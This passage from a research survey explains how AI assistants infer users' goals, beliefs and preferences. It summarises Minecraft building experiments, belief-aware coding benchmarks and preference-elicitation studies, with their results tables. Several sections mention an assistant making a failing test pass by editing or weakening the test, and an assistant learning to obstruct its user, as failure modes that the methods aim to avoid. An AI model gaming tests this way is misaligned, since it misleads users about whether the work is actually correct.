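1. the KL divergence from the search's choice of action to the policy head's, so that the policy head learns to reproduce the search;
2. the squared error of the value head against the reward that followed;
3. −ln p̂(θ | h), which is small when the goal head gives the true house a high probability;
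4. the KL divergence between the goal head's present prediction and the one it made when the program collected the data;
5. −ln p̂(aᴴ | h), which does for the person's actions what the third term does for the goal.

The third term requires the true goal, which is available because the simulator chose the house. The fourth keeps the goal head from overfitting to the most recent houses. In a small test, the assistant built 18% of the house without this term and 25% with it, though the margins of error overlapped.

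### Results in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation and with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from the rewards. All three assistants helped simulated people build houses that were not in the training data.

| Simulated person | Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke |
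|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded players | None | – | 200 |
| Imitation of recorded players | PPO, four versions | 0–7% | 191–203 |
| Imitation of recorded players | AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| Imitation of recorded players | AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 27.3% | 158 |
| Imitation combined with planning | None | – | 245 |
| Imitation combined with planning | Trained by imitation | 2.9% | 241 |
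| Imitation combined with planning | AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

PPO probably failed because its rewards were too noisy. The shared reward depends partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about a block is often wrong. Most placements lose points early in training, so the easiest thing to learn is to build nothing. The best PPO version received rewards only for its own actions, along with an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions no longer solves the assistance game and could teach the assistant to get in the person's way so that it can place the blocks itself.

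Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in a random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

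The choice of human model affected how well the assistants helped. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight human models. Two were reinforcement learners that built houses as well as they could. Three imitated players' actions, using all or half of 18 recorded sessions by five players. The other three used piKL, a method that combines the imitation models with tree search. After five minutes, real players had finished 42% of a house on average, compared with 96–97% for the reinforcement learners, 13–18% for the imitators and 40–44% for the piKL models. The reinforcement learners were also by far the worst at predicting real players' next actions, while the piKL models were nearly as good as the imitators.

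Assistants trained with the reinforcement learners did worst when working with the other simulated people, and those trained with piKL did best. One possible reason, based on the formula for the posterior, is that a model of a flawless builder gives clumsy actions almost no probability, so one mistake by a real player can nearly rule out the right house. More broadly, any design of this kind can go wrong when its model of people is inaccurate.

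### What the Minecraft results show about goal estimates

None of these experiments compares a separate goal estimate with full preference training. Laidlaw and colleagues left that comparison out because raters would have had to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left helps more than a step up. The imitation assistant took the place of a preference-trained one. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from only nine sessions with a human expert as the helper, so its 3% is weak evidence about what imitation could do with more data.

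The comparison with PPO is closer, but the two methods still differed in several ways. AssistanceZero had the true goals as labels, used search during training, and trained on about 8.2 million steps against PPO's 4.9 million. The labels alone do not explain the gap. When the researchers gave PPO a goal head and trained it on the same labels, the best version built 2.8% of the house, compared with 7.2% for the best version without a goal head. But PPO did not use the predicted goal to choose its actions, while AssistanceZero used it in its search. AssistanceZero's advantage may therefore come from planning with a goal estimate or simply from planning. Testing a program that searched using predicted rewards, without predicting the goal, would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

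Switching off the search after training did not reduce the assistant's performance. Every action then came from the policy head, which used the history but not the goal head's output, although the two heads share most of the network. In this experiment, the explicit goal estimate helped to train the assistant, but the assistant no longer needed it to act.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how the method might apply to language models, though they have not built such a system. Chat messages would be the actions, a language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. In a coding version, the goal would be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user. An assistant that made a visible test pass by weakening it would gain nothing if the hidden tests still failed.

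### What the user believes about the assistant

In the formal definition of an assistance game, the human model depends only on the state and the goal. Real people also react to what they think the assistant is about to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fire that a person and a robot can put out only if one fetches a hydrant and the other an extinguisher. If the robot assumes the person will take the nearer tool, the hydrant, it makes the long trip to the extinguisher. If it expects the person to watch and adapt, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which is quicker.

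Yu and colleagues model the person as watching the robot's movements and using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal it might have. They trained an agent with PPO against simulated partners built on this model, and report that it worked significantly better with real people than agents that ignored what the person believed about the robot's goal. Their experiments had close to 1,000 participants in total. PPO worked here, unlike in Minecraft, but each player had only two goals to choose from on an 8-by-8 grid.

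False beliefs about the assistant can also distort the request. A programmer who thinks that the assistant cannot edit test files has no reason to forbid it, and writes only "make the failing test pass". If the assistant takes those words as the whole objective, the easiest way to make the test pass is to change the test. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat the stated objective as evidence about what the user expected to happen, given what the user believed the agent could do. Their earlier *Goal Alignment* (2024) proposed recovering a user's goal from an objective stated under such false beliefs.

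In this framework, an expectation is a limit on how often the agent visits certain states. For example, "Never change the test file" is a limit of zero visits to any state in which the file has changed. The user picks a reward function that would lead to the expected behaviour if the user's beliefs about the agent were true. The reward function is misspecified if an optimal policy for it, given what the agent can really do, breaks at least one expectation.

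Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function works under both the user's beliefs and the facts. Suppose a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward the supervisor would accept favours the wrong switch. The example depends on attaching the reward to pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work under both the supervisor's beliefs and the facts. The example is therefore a good reason to tell an assistant what result one wants rather than which steps to take. Telling it to "update the test" is like naming a switch, and goes wrong if the test was already correct.

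Their algorithm works backwards from the stated reward, first computing the optimal policies in the world as the user imagines it. A state that none of these policies reaches may be one the user wants to avoid, and a state that all of them reach may be one the user wants. In the coding example, the imagined solutions all repair the code and never touch the test file. The algorithm then looks for a policy in the real world that reaches every state the user may want and none that the user may want to avoid. Repairing the code does both, so the assistant doesn't need to ask anything. If the repair also required a change to a configuration file that the programmer had not thought of, the assistant would ask whether it had to leave that file alone. It keeps asking such questions until it finds a policy that meets the remaining expectations or establishes that none exists.

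In tests on five kinds of grid world, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which looks for a single true reward behind the stated one, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That method could not ask questions, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of modelling the user's beliefs from the benefit of asking. A third method, which does ask questions, did not finish within 30 minutes on any grid.

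The largest assumption is that the algorithm already knows what the user believes about the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan refer to other work for learning those beliefs, but for the coding assistant, learning them is much of the problem. Their guarantee that no expectation goes unmet also relies on truthful answers, and in these tests a program supplied them.

### Learning to infer goals without labels

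AssistanceZero learned to estimate goals because the simulator could reveal the true ones. MindZero, the system by Zhang and colleagues for helper agents, replaces these labels with a test of how well a hypothesis explains what the person did. A language model reads the person's actions and proposes several hypotheses mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ. Its training reward is

Σᵢ qᵢ [ln P(actions | mᵢ) + ln P(mᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

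P(actions | mᵢ) is the probability that a person with mental state mᵢ would have acted this way. A planner estimates it in a simple grid world, and a large language model estimates it in simulated households. P(mᵢ) is how plausible the hypothesis mᵢ was before the actions were observed. The last term rewards spreading the probability over several hypotheses.

For a fixed list of distinct hypotheses, the reward is highest when the qᵢ follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior probability that the programmer thought the requirement had changed is 0.2, and the evidence is again ten times as likely in that case (0.5 against 0.05). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.10 and 0.04, which normalize to the same 0.71 and 0.29 as before. Reporting these probabilities gives a reward of ln 0.14, or about −1.97. Reporting certainty that the programmer thought so gives ln 0.10, or about −2.30, so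 training discourages overconfidence even though no label records what the programmer thought.

The prior is needed because a vague hypothesis can explain anything. In the household task, a goal that includes every object in the kitchen makes any action look likely. MindZero still depends on a model of the human, in this case the planner or language model that estimates how likely the actions were.

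Zhang and colleagues measured how much faster a simulated person finished a household task with help. MindZero, built on a model with 4 billion parameters, achieved a speedup of 19.1%, which means about 16% less time. Without MindZero's training, the same model achieved 2.3%, while GPT-5.2 achieved 9.4% and Gemini-3-Flash 17.7%. MindZero's speedup fell to 10.3% when it was allowed only one hypothesis, and to 5.2% without the term that spreads probability across hypotheses. In the grid world, MindZero achieved 23–25% and the other models almost nothing. However, MindZero was told there that the person always picks up the nearer object first, and the untrained models were not.

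With 12 real people, the speedup was 19.7% for MindZero and 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, which had no special training for the task. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. A large general model may therefore infer household goals about as well as a small one trained to do so. The same planner used the hypotheses from both models, so the study compared two sources of goal estimates and did not test an assistant trained to choose helpful actions directly.

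The grid-world planner scores each action by Σᵢ qᵢ V(a | mᵢ), its average value over the hypotheses. The planner can therefore hedge between likely goals, but the score assigns no value to asking which goal is right, because each V(a | mᵢ) is computed as if the goal were already known.

### Choosing which questions to ask

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) introduces PEP (Preference Elicitation with Priors), a method that asks questions of users about whom the assistant knows nothing. The paper gives the example of two people who ask what to do about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen, but doesn't know this and so won't mention it. The other has a race tomorrow and wants fast relief. A task like this can have 20–30 criteria on which users differ, such as safety, urgency or tone, though each user cares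 about only two to four.

PEP first learns how preferences on different criteria correlate, using the complete preference profiles of many simulated users. It then asks a new user about one criterion at a time and updates its predictions for all the others. Suppose that half of users are casual and half formal, and that 90% of casual users and 10% of formal users want a conversational tone. If a new user rejects that tone, the probability that the user is formal rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If 80% of formal users and 20% of casual users want precise definitions, the probability that this user wants them is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, although PEP has not asked about definitions. The version that Bose and colleagues tested uses a linear model with about 10,000 parameters instead of user types, but the inference is similar.

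PEP can choose each question by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's other preferences. Information gain differs from the value of asking about the failing test, because an answer can be informative without changing the response. PEP also asks a fixed number of questions and does not weigh the burden they place on the user.

After five questions, PEP passes its predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response. Bose and colleagues compared PEP with Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained to ask the questions by reinforcement learning, with a score for the final response as the only reward. A third method asked nothing and used the population's average preferences. The scores below run from 0, for a response written without any preferences, to 100, for one written with the user's true profile.

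| Questions from | PEP | Reinforcement learning | Population average, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 77.4 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 80.1 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Social situations | 87.3 | 71.3 | 82.1 |
| Common sense | 78.2 | 55.2 | 72.4 |

PEP averages 80.8 and the reinforcement learner 68.5. The population average scores 75.5 without asking anything, so more than half of PEP's lead comes from knowing what most people want. That knowledge also helps explain the claim that PEP needs far fewer questions. On social situations and common sense, the reinforcement learner scored lower after fifteen questions than PEP did after one, but it also scored well below the population average, which asks none.

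PEP adapted more to its users than the reinforcement learner did. When two users gave different answers to the same question, PEP's next question differed 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the reinforcement learner. In one example, PEP next asked a user who liked a conversational tone about humour and a user who disliked it about formal definitions, while the reinforcement learner asked both about academic citations. On mathematics, the reinforcement learner asked every user the same questions in the same order. Yet choosing questions adaptively added little to PEP's own results. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the user's true profile, compared with 21% for five random ones. Most of the benefit of asking came from the learned links between criteria, since without them PEP stayed close to the population average however many questions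 it asked.

Bose and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning struggles because one score at the end does not show which question helped. With 20 criteria, five questions can be asked in about 1.9 million different sequences, though that number overstates the difficulty for a neural network, which can apply what it learns from one sequence to similar ones. The paper also says that both systems drew on the same preference data, but PEP received a label for every criterion while the reinforcement learner had only users' answers and the final score. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of training signal as well as two designs. The paper does not test a neural network trained directly on the complete profiles without a separate belief about the user, which would better show whether the explicit model matters.

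## Stating the inferred expectation before answering

A language model can also write down what it thinks the user wants or believes, and then use that statement to answer. Given the failing test and a recent note about a revised specification, it might write "The programmer thinks the requirement has changed" and then update the test. This needs no separate planner or table of probabilities, and people can read the statement.

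Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, express the two steps as

Ŝ = argmax over S of P(S | demonstrations, instruction, scene)

Â = argmax over A of P(A | instruction, Ŝ, scene)

Here S is a possible preference, A is a possible sequence of actions, the demonstrations are records of what the user did before, and argmax picks the most probable option. The first line keeps only one preference, whereas the formula with m kept a probability for every mental state. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.71 to a changed requirement and 0.29 to a correct test. If it keeps only the first possibility, the same edit still looks best, but the 0.29 is missing from the second step, so the assistant has no reason to ask the user. A careful statement could mention both possibilities, though most of the experiments below require a single answer.

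The second line omits the demonstrations, so the user's past behaviour can affect the plan only through the statement. In other designs, the model writes the statement and the answer in one response. It can then still draw on the whole conversation when it answers, and the answer may not follow from the statement.

### Direct, silent and stated inference

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark around a simulated household robot. An instruction such as "prepare an apple" leaves open whether to wash the apple, whether to cut it and where to put it. The benchmark has 290 possible preferences: 75 about how to carry out an action, such as filling a glass halfway, 135 about where things go and 80 about the order of tasks. Each of its 5,000 evaluation groups contains three demonstrations and a new instruction in a new room. The demonstrations are unlabeled and can show several habits at once, so the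 model has to work out which habit matters for the instruction. The main results cover only the preferences about placement and order.

The score is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements of actions needed to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans average about 16 actions for placement and 36 for ordering. The table gives the average error over both kinds of task. Models with text input received a log of the actions and a description of the scene, while the others received video.

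| Model | Input | Plans directly | States the preference first | Receives the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | text | 14.00 | 7.45 | 4.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | text | 14.10 | 8.20 | 4.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | text | 14.63 | 7.21 | 5.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | text | 23.26 | 17.56 | 13.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | video | 16.62 | 8.43 | 5.20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | video | 25.35 | 21.24 | 11.10 |
| EILEV | video | 22.99 | 22.96 | 18.88 |

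For both GPT-5.5 and Gemini, stating the preference before planning closes about 72% of the gap between planning directly and planning with the true preference. In one example, the demonstrations show a user who washes fruit before cutting it. Gemini often skipped the washing when it planned directly, but it was much more likely to turn on the tap when it first wrote that the user goes to the sink before using the knife.

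EILEV, a small model trained on first-person video, gained nothing from stating the preference first. Poor inference is only part of the reason, since LLaVA-NeXT named the right preference even less often (31% of the time against 36%) and still improved. The two models differ more in how well they plan from a preference. Giving them the true preference cut LLaVA-NeXT's error by more than half but EILEV's by less than a fifth, so EILEV had little to gain from stating one it inferred itself.

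The direct condition never mentions preferences, so comparing it with the stated condition mixes the effect of thinking about the user's preference with the effect of writing it down. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues added a silent condition for two models, prompting them to infer the preference internally and output only the plan.

| Model and task | Direct | Silent | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
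| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 8.72 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordering | 24.51 | 15.73 | 12.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall | 16.62 | 10.14 | 8.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, placement | 14.74 | 9.24 | 9.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordering | 31.79 | 28.13 | 25.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, overall | 23.26 | 18.68 | 17.56 |

(Gemini's overall figure for stated inference is 8.19 here and 8.43 in the main results because the paper gives two values for ordering, 12.10 and 12.57.)

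Inferring the preference without stating it brings 77% of the total improvement for Gemini and 80% for Llama. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the preference matters most and that stating it adds a further, consistent gain. On placement tasks, though, that gain is tiny for Gemini, and Llama does slightly better without the statement. Almost all of the benefit of stating the preference comes from ordering tasks, where plans are more than twice as long. Xu and colleagues suggest that a written rule keeps the model from dropping a subtle constraint partway through.

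The prompts may also favour the stated condition. The prompt for stating a preference lists all the possible preferences and asks the model to choose one, while the prompt for planning directly has no such list. The paper does not print the prompt for silent inference. From the list, which an assistant for real users would not have, the model can learn what kind of habit to look for. For placement, it may not need much more. GPT-5.5 named the right placement preference 82% of the time without seeing any demonstrations, compared with 92% when it saw them. For ordering, the figures were 19% and 78%, so the demonstrations mattered much more.

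Wrong statements are also unlikely to account for all the remaining error. When GPT-5.5 was given the true preference, its placement plans were off by only 0.14 actions on average. If its own correct statements had worked equally well, the 7.5% of statements that were wrong would have had to cause about 30 errors each to raise the average to the observed 2.41, and 30 errors is nearly twice the length of a typical correct plan. The scoring accepts statements close in meaning to the true preference, so some that counted as correct may have been too loosely worded for the planner.

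Xu and colleagues also claim that a preference put into words carries over to new rooms, while direct imitation stays tied to the room in which the model saw the behavior. They measured how often models named the right preference when the room changed. On ordering tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 87% to 78% and Gemini's from 68% to 52%. But both models stated the preference, and GPT-5.5 was given text while Gemini was given video. The test therefore shows that inference from text holds up better than inference from video when the room changes. To support the claim, the test would need to compare stated with unstated preferences for the same model and input.

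### How much the statement should cover

A model can describe its user in one sentence or fill in a form with an entry for everything that might matter. *PreferenceScene* (Noh, Lee and Kang, 2026) compares something close to these two options in a system that designs 3D rooms. The user comments on pictures of a room over three turns. The system keeps a plan with one value for each of ten features, such as "pale oak planks" for the floor, and a language model rewrites the entire plan after each comment. People comment on only a few things at a time. In these tests, the simulated user mentioned four or five of the ten features per turn and never mentioned about a third of them. Because every feature needs a value, a remark that the room feels cold can lead the model to change the lamps and the wood as well as the walls.

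In the ablation, the language model wrote a free description of the room instead of the plan, and a separate call turned the description into values. Noh and colleagues measured the share of the user's hidden wishes that a vision model could recognise in pictures of the final room. Without the plan, this share fell from 67.1% to 63.5% when the user's instruction had stated about half of the wishes, and from 56.5% to 49.5% when it had stated none. Both versions put the inferred preferences into words, so the result supports a structured statement over a free one but doesn't show whether writing a statement helps at all. The separate call also could not see the conversation, so it could not recover anything the description left out.

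A coding assistant could use a form in the same way, with entries for what the programmer thinks the test should check, which files the assistant may edit and how large a change the programmer would accept. The assistant would then have to consider the test file even if the programmer didn't mention it in the request. However, a form covers only what its designer thought to include, and programming tasks are harder to divide into ten features than rooms are.

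Noh and colleagues also had ten people design 20 rooms for themselves with the full system. Average satisfaction rose from 5.2 out of 10 in the first turn to 5.8 in the third. The participants said the room had stayed about the same in 23 of 40 comparisons with the previous turn and had improved in 14. These participants did not try the version without a plan.

### Prompting a model to consider the user's beliefs

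The studies of household habits and furnished rooms concern preferences, whereas *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where a request rests on a false belief, as the one about the failing test may. In the paper's example, a program stops because it cannot find a package, and the user asks the assistant to reinstall that package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. Reinstalling would do what the user asked but would not fix the error.

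Such requests may be common. Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of the instructions in real sessions between programmers and coding agents to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The researchers call this annotation exploratory.

The benchmark has 390 cases from software engineering, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. One language model wrote the user's mistaken belief and the request that follows from it, and another scores the solutions. In one setting, the assistant model only has to help the user. In the other, the model is prompted to infer the user's belief and relevant background and use them in the solution, all in one response.

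GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions averaged 24.4 out of 100 across the four subject areas when the model was prompted only for help, and 37.5 when it was prompted to state the user's belief and background first. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, rose from 19.6 to 31.2. The other four models gained between 1.9 and 5.7 points. Scores improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. Claude Sonnet 5 lost about four points on personal preferences, and the smallest Qwen model lost a fraction of a point on software engineering.

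The larger gains came from directing the reasoning at the user, not from more reasoning in general. When the prompt told the models to think step by step without mentioning the user's beliefs, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B 20.7. But Ruan and colleagues did not ask any model to consider the user's belief silently, so the gain could come from the extra attention to that belief rather than from writing it down, as most of the gain did in Xu and colleagues' silent condition.

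The prompt may also hint at the user's mistake. The user is mistaken in every benchmark case, so any prompt that draws attention to the user's beliefs directs the assistant towards the problem. An assistant that doubted every request would score well but would exasperate a programmer whose test was right. To measure this drawback, the benchmark would need cases in which the user's belief is correct.

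Evidence from earlier in the conversation made a bigger difference than the prompt. After ten turns, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score in the setting that asks for the belief rose from 37.5 to 68.4. Only that setting included conversation histories, so it is unknown whether stating the belief still helps when the model has this extra evidence.

### Whether a good answer needs explicit reasoning about beliefs

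Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others. In most tests of it, a language model reads about a situation and answers a question about what someone in it believes. Ruan and colleagues object that a model can answer such questions correctly and still treat a mistaken request as a complete specification. Training for the tests may not help. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* cites a study by Gong and colleagues (2026) in which methods that raised scores on static tests did not always improve live interaction.

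A model does not seem to need a good statement of the user's belief to produce a good solution. On BASIS, solutions improved faster than inferred beliefs as histories grew longer. On personal preferences, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 49 points for its solutions and 25 for its inferred beliefs between no history and ten turns. The two scores use different checklists, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Ruan and colleagues cautiously conclude that solving the problem does not guarantee an accurate understanding of the user.

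There is also evidence that the content of a statement matters. Ruan and colleagues gave models the user's true belief and background, which generally improved their solutions. Substituting those of a randomly chosen other user lowered the average score of every model they tested. If a statement helped only by giving the model more text to work with, another user's belief should have helped too. A confident wrong statement can therefore make the assistant's answers worse than no statement would.

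### Training the statement

A prompt can only draw out what a model already does fairly well. Training can improve the inference itself, but it needs something to compare the stated expectation with, and real users' beliefs are not recorded. Ruan and colleagues use the belief supplied with each invented scenario. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* uses the user's next reply. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, use the profile they gave a simulated user.

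Ruan and colleagues train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the reward

r = 0.1 r_format + 0.25 r_belief + 0.25 r_profile + 0.4 r_solution

where r_format is for using the required layout and the other terms score the inferred belief, the user's background and the solution. The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that every attempt at the failing test makes the wrong edit. With a reward for the solution alone, all of them would score zero and the model would learn nothing. With the combined reward, an attempt that correctly states that the programmer thinks the requirement has changed earns 0.35, while one that gets only the layout right earns 0.1, so the model learns to make that diagnosis.

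Oddly, these weights can lead training to favour an accurate description of the user over a useful solution. If each term is either 0 or 1, an attempt with a correct belief and background but a useless solution earns 0.6, while one that solves the problem but misjudges the user earns 0.5.

After training, the average solution score with ten turns of history rose from 31.6 to 41.1, and the belief score from 34.5 to 45.4. Solutions also improved by 9 points on cultural knowledge, which was not among the training subjects. In one software case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on wrong certificate paths. The untrained model accepted this and suggested tidying the paths, while the trained one found that the program was not passing on its security settings. The main results do not show whether the belief reward contributed to the gains, because they compare the trained model only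 with the untrained one, and not with a model given the same training but rewarded for the solution alone.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* has an ablation of this kind. In each round, its assistant asks a question, submits its last draft as final or writes a new draft. A fixed classifier reads the predicted reply to each draft and decides whether the draft needs revision. For each draft, training adds the loss

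−(1/n) ln π(u | conversation, drafts and predictions so far)

where u is the reply that the user gave and n is its length in tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. The loss is small when the assistant considered the actual reply likely. The user never sees the discarded drafts, so after the conversation a simulated user says how it would have replied to them. The rest of the training is GRPO with a reward for the finished task and a small penalty for the user's time and effort. A cap keeps the prediction loss from having more than half as much influence on each update as the reward.

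An assistant that predicts the user's reply doesn't have to state the belief behind it. For example, it can predict "Why did you touch the test?" without stating that the programmer thought the test was right. The advantage of predicting replies is that every conversation already contains the labels, which are the user's actual replies.

Zhao and colleagues have their model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, write out a profile of the user at every turn. The profile has entries such as interests, occupation and personality. A simulated user with a fixed profile chats with the model and reveals itself gradually. The profile reward is

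2 × (number of correct entries) / (entries the model listed + entries in the true profile)

If the true profile has ten entries and the model lists six, four of them correct, the reward is 8/16, or 0.5. Two more wrong guesses would lower it to 8/18, or about 0.44, so the reward discourages padding. A second reward is 1 if a judge model finds the reply natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 if it fails on any of these. In the paper's definition, this second reward also depends on how well the reply fits the inferred profile, so on its own it could reward a reply that matches a mistaken profile.

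The next table shows how much each method gained from checking the statement. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and task | Untrained | Trained, statement not checked | Trained, statement checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIS, solutions after ten turns | 31.6 | – | 41.1 |
| *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, mathematics | 69.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, coding | 34.0 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
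| *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, writing | 13.7 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, fit with the user's profile | 8.0 | 66.2 | 73.4 |

Where the comparison has been made, most of the improvement comes without checking the stated expectation. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the response reward alone accounts for 58 of the 65 points gained. The profile reward adds the other 7, though its advantage ranges from about 1 to 13 points in individual turns. Used alone, the profile reward raises the score to only 45.5, because the model learns to describe the user but does not reliably turn the description into suitable replies. That is still a large improvement, given that nothing rewarded the replies directly.

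For *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, the gains in mathematics and coding are about the size of the standard errors, so neither is convincing by itself. But the prediction loss raised the score in all three subjects, with and without the penalty for effort. It also reduced the number of replies the simulated user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, though hardly at all in mathematics. The "untrained" column uses a simpler prompt without drafts or predictions, so the difference between the first and second columns includes the benefit of drafting and predicting. A stronger baseline, trained with ordinary GRPO and the simple prompt, scored 74.1 in mathematics, 48.9 in coding and 17.9 in writing. In coding, it beat the version that drafted and revised without learning to predict replies.

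That version learned little about its users. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* measures the word overlap between the predicted and real replies on a scale from 0 to 100. In coding, the overlap was 43.8 with the prediction loss and 12.8 without it, and in writing it was 35.8 and 15.8. Rewarding the outcome therefore did not lead the model to state accurate predictions, even though it wrote a prediction for every draft and used it to revise. Yet its task scores were only a few points lower than with the loss. An assistant can evidently benefit from rereading and revising its work even when it understands the user poorly.

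After training, the assistant almost stopped asking questions in mathematics and coding. It asked in none of the mathematics rounds and 2.9% of the coding rounds, but in 32.7% of the writing rounds, where the opening request leaves most of the document unspecified. When the researchers pushed it to keep asking, its scores fell in all three subjects. With a short program, showing a draft may be a quick way to find out what the user expects. A draft would work less well for finding out whether the assistant may change a test, particularly if the programmer might accept the edit without reading it.

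Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary preference training. On the same 3-billion-parameter model, DPO reached an average fit of 45.3 and imitation of suitable replies 44.3, against 73.4 for their method. On profiles with unfamiliar kinds of entry, DPO scored 27.3 and their method 52.7. When the simulated user's preferences changed at the sixth turn, the DPO model fell from 71.6 to 25.7, while theirs dropped slightly and recovered. However, DPO learned from a fixed set of replies, while their method learned from live conversations. The version trained with the response reward alone scored 66.2, which suggests that the conversations account for most of the gap. When prompted to criticise and rewrite its own replies, GPT-4o had a higher average fit than their method on both familiar profiles (74.6) and unfamiliar ones (54.7), although the abstract says that the method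 surpasses GPT-4o.

All three training methods use language models to play users or write scenarios, and the developers know the belief or profile assigned in each case. In real conversations, they would have only the user's replies to the drafts that the assistant chose to show.

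## Explicit user models used in training and absent when answering

A developer can also use an explicit user model only during training. A separate program tracks what the user wants or believes and produces the examples or scores from which the assistant learns. The developer then discards that program, and the assistant answers from the conversation alone. AssistanceZero proved able to work this way when it built as much of the house without its search as with it. The methods below are designed to do so from the start.

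### Bayesian teaching

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a flight-booking task simple enough for a computer to calculate exactly what can be inferred about the user from the evidence. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. A simulated user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where a negative weight means that the user prefers low values. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0 leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. For each flight, the user multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, then chooses the flight with the highest total.

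The teacher is a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it applies

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(θ) × 1[a user with weights θ would make this choice]

where θ is the list of weights and the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. It then averages the weights of the users still in the running and recommends the flight that scores best on that average.

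Suppose there are only four possible users, who care about price and duration, and three flights. The table shows how each user scores them.

| Possible user (weights on price and duration) | Cheap and slow (0.2, 0.9) | Expensive and fast (0.8, 0.1) | In between (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only (−1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Duration only (0, −1) | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Both equally (−1, −1) | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
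| Mainly price (−1, −0.5) | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.6 |

If the user picks the flight in between, that choice rules out the first two users and raises the probability of each of the other two from 0.25 to 0.5. The average weights of the remaining two are −1 and −0.75. Now suppose the two contenders in the next round are flights at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.2). The first scores −0.725 on the average weights and the second −0.75, so the Bayesian Assistant recommends the first. This recommendation will be wrong if the user cares about both features equally, but the user's choice will show which of the two remaining users this is.

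Untrained language models learned little from such choices. Qiu and colleagues tested eight, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, and most hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, was right 37% of the time after five rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. It did no better after 30 rounds or with a prompt to think step by step. People who played the assistant improved over the five rounds but also fell well short of the Bayesian Assistant.

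Qiu and colleagues also gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user in words, but Gemma's recommendations stayed about as accurate as before. Gemma therefore had trouble both inferring the user's preferences and using a description of them, and an explicit user model at answering time could not fix the second problem. The larger and newer models that planned household tasks did benefit from a correct statement of the user's preference, so they may not have this weakness.

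### Learning from guesses and from right answers

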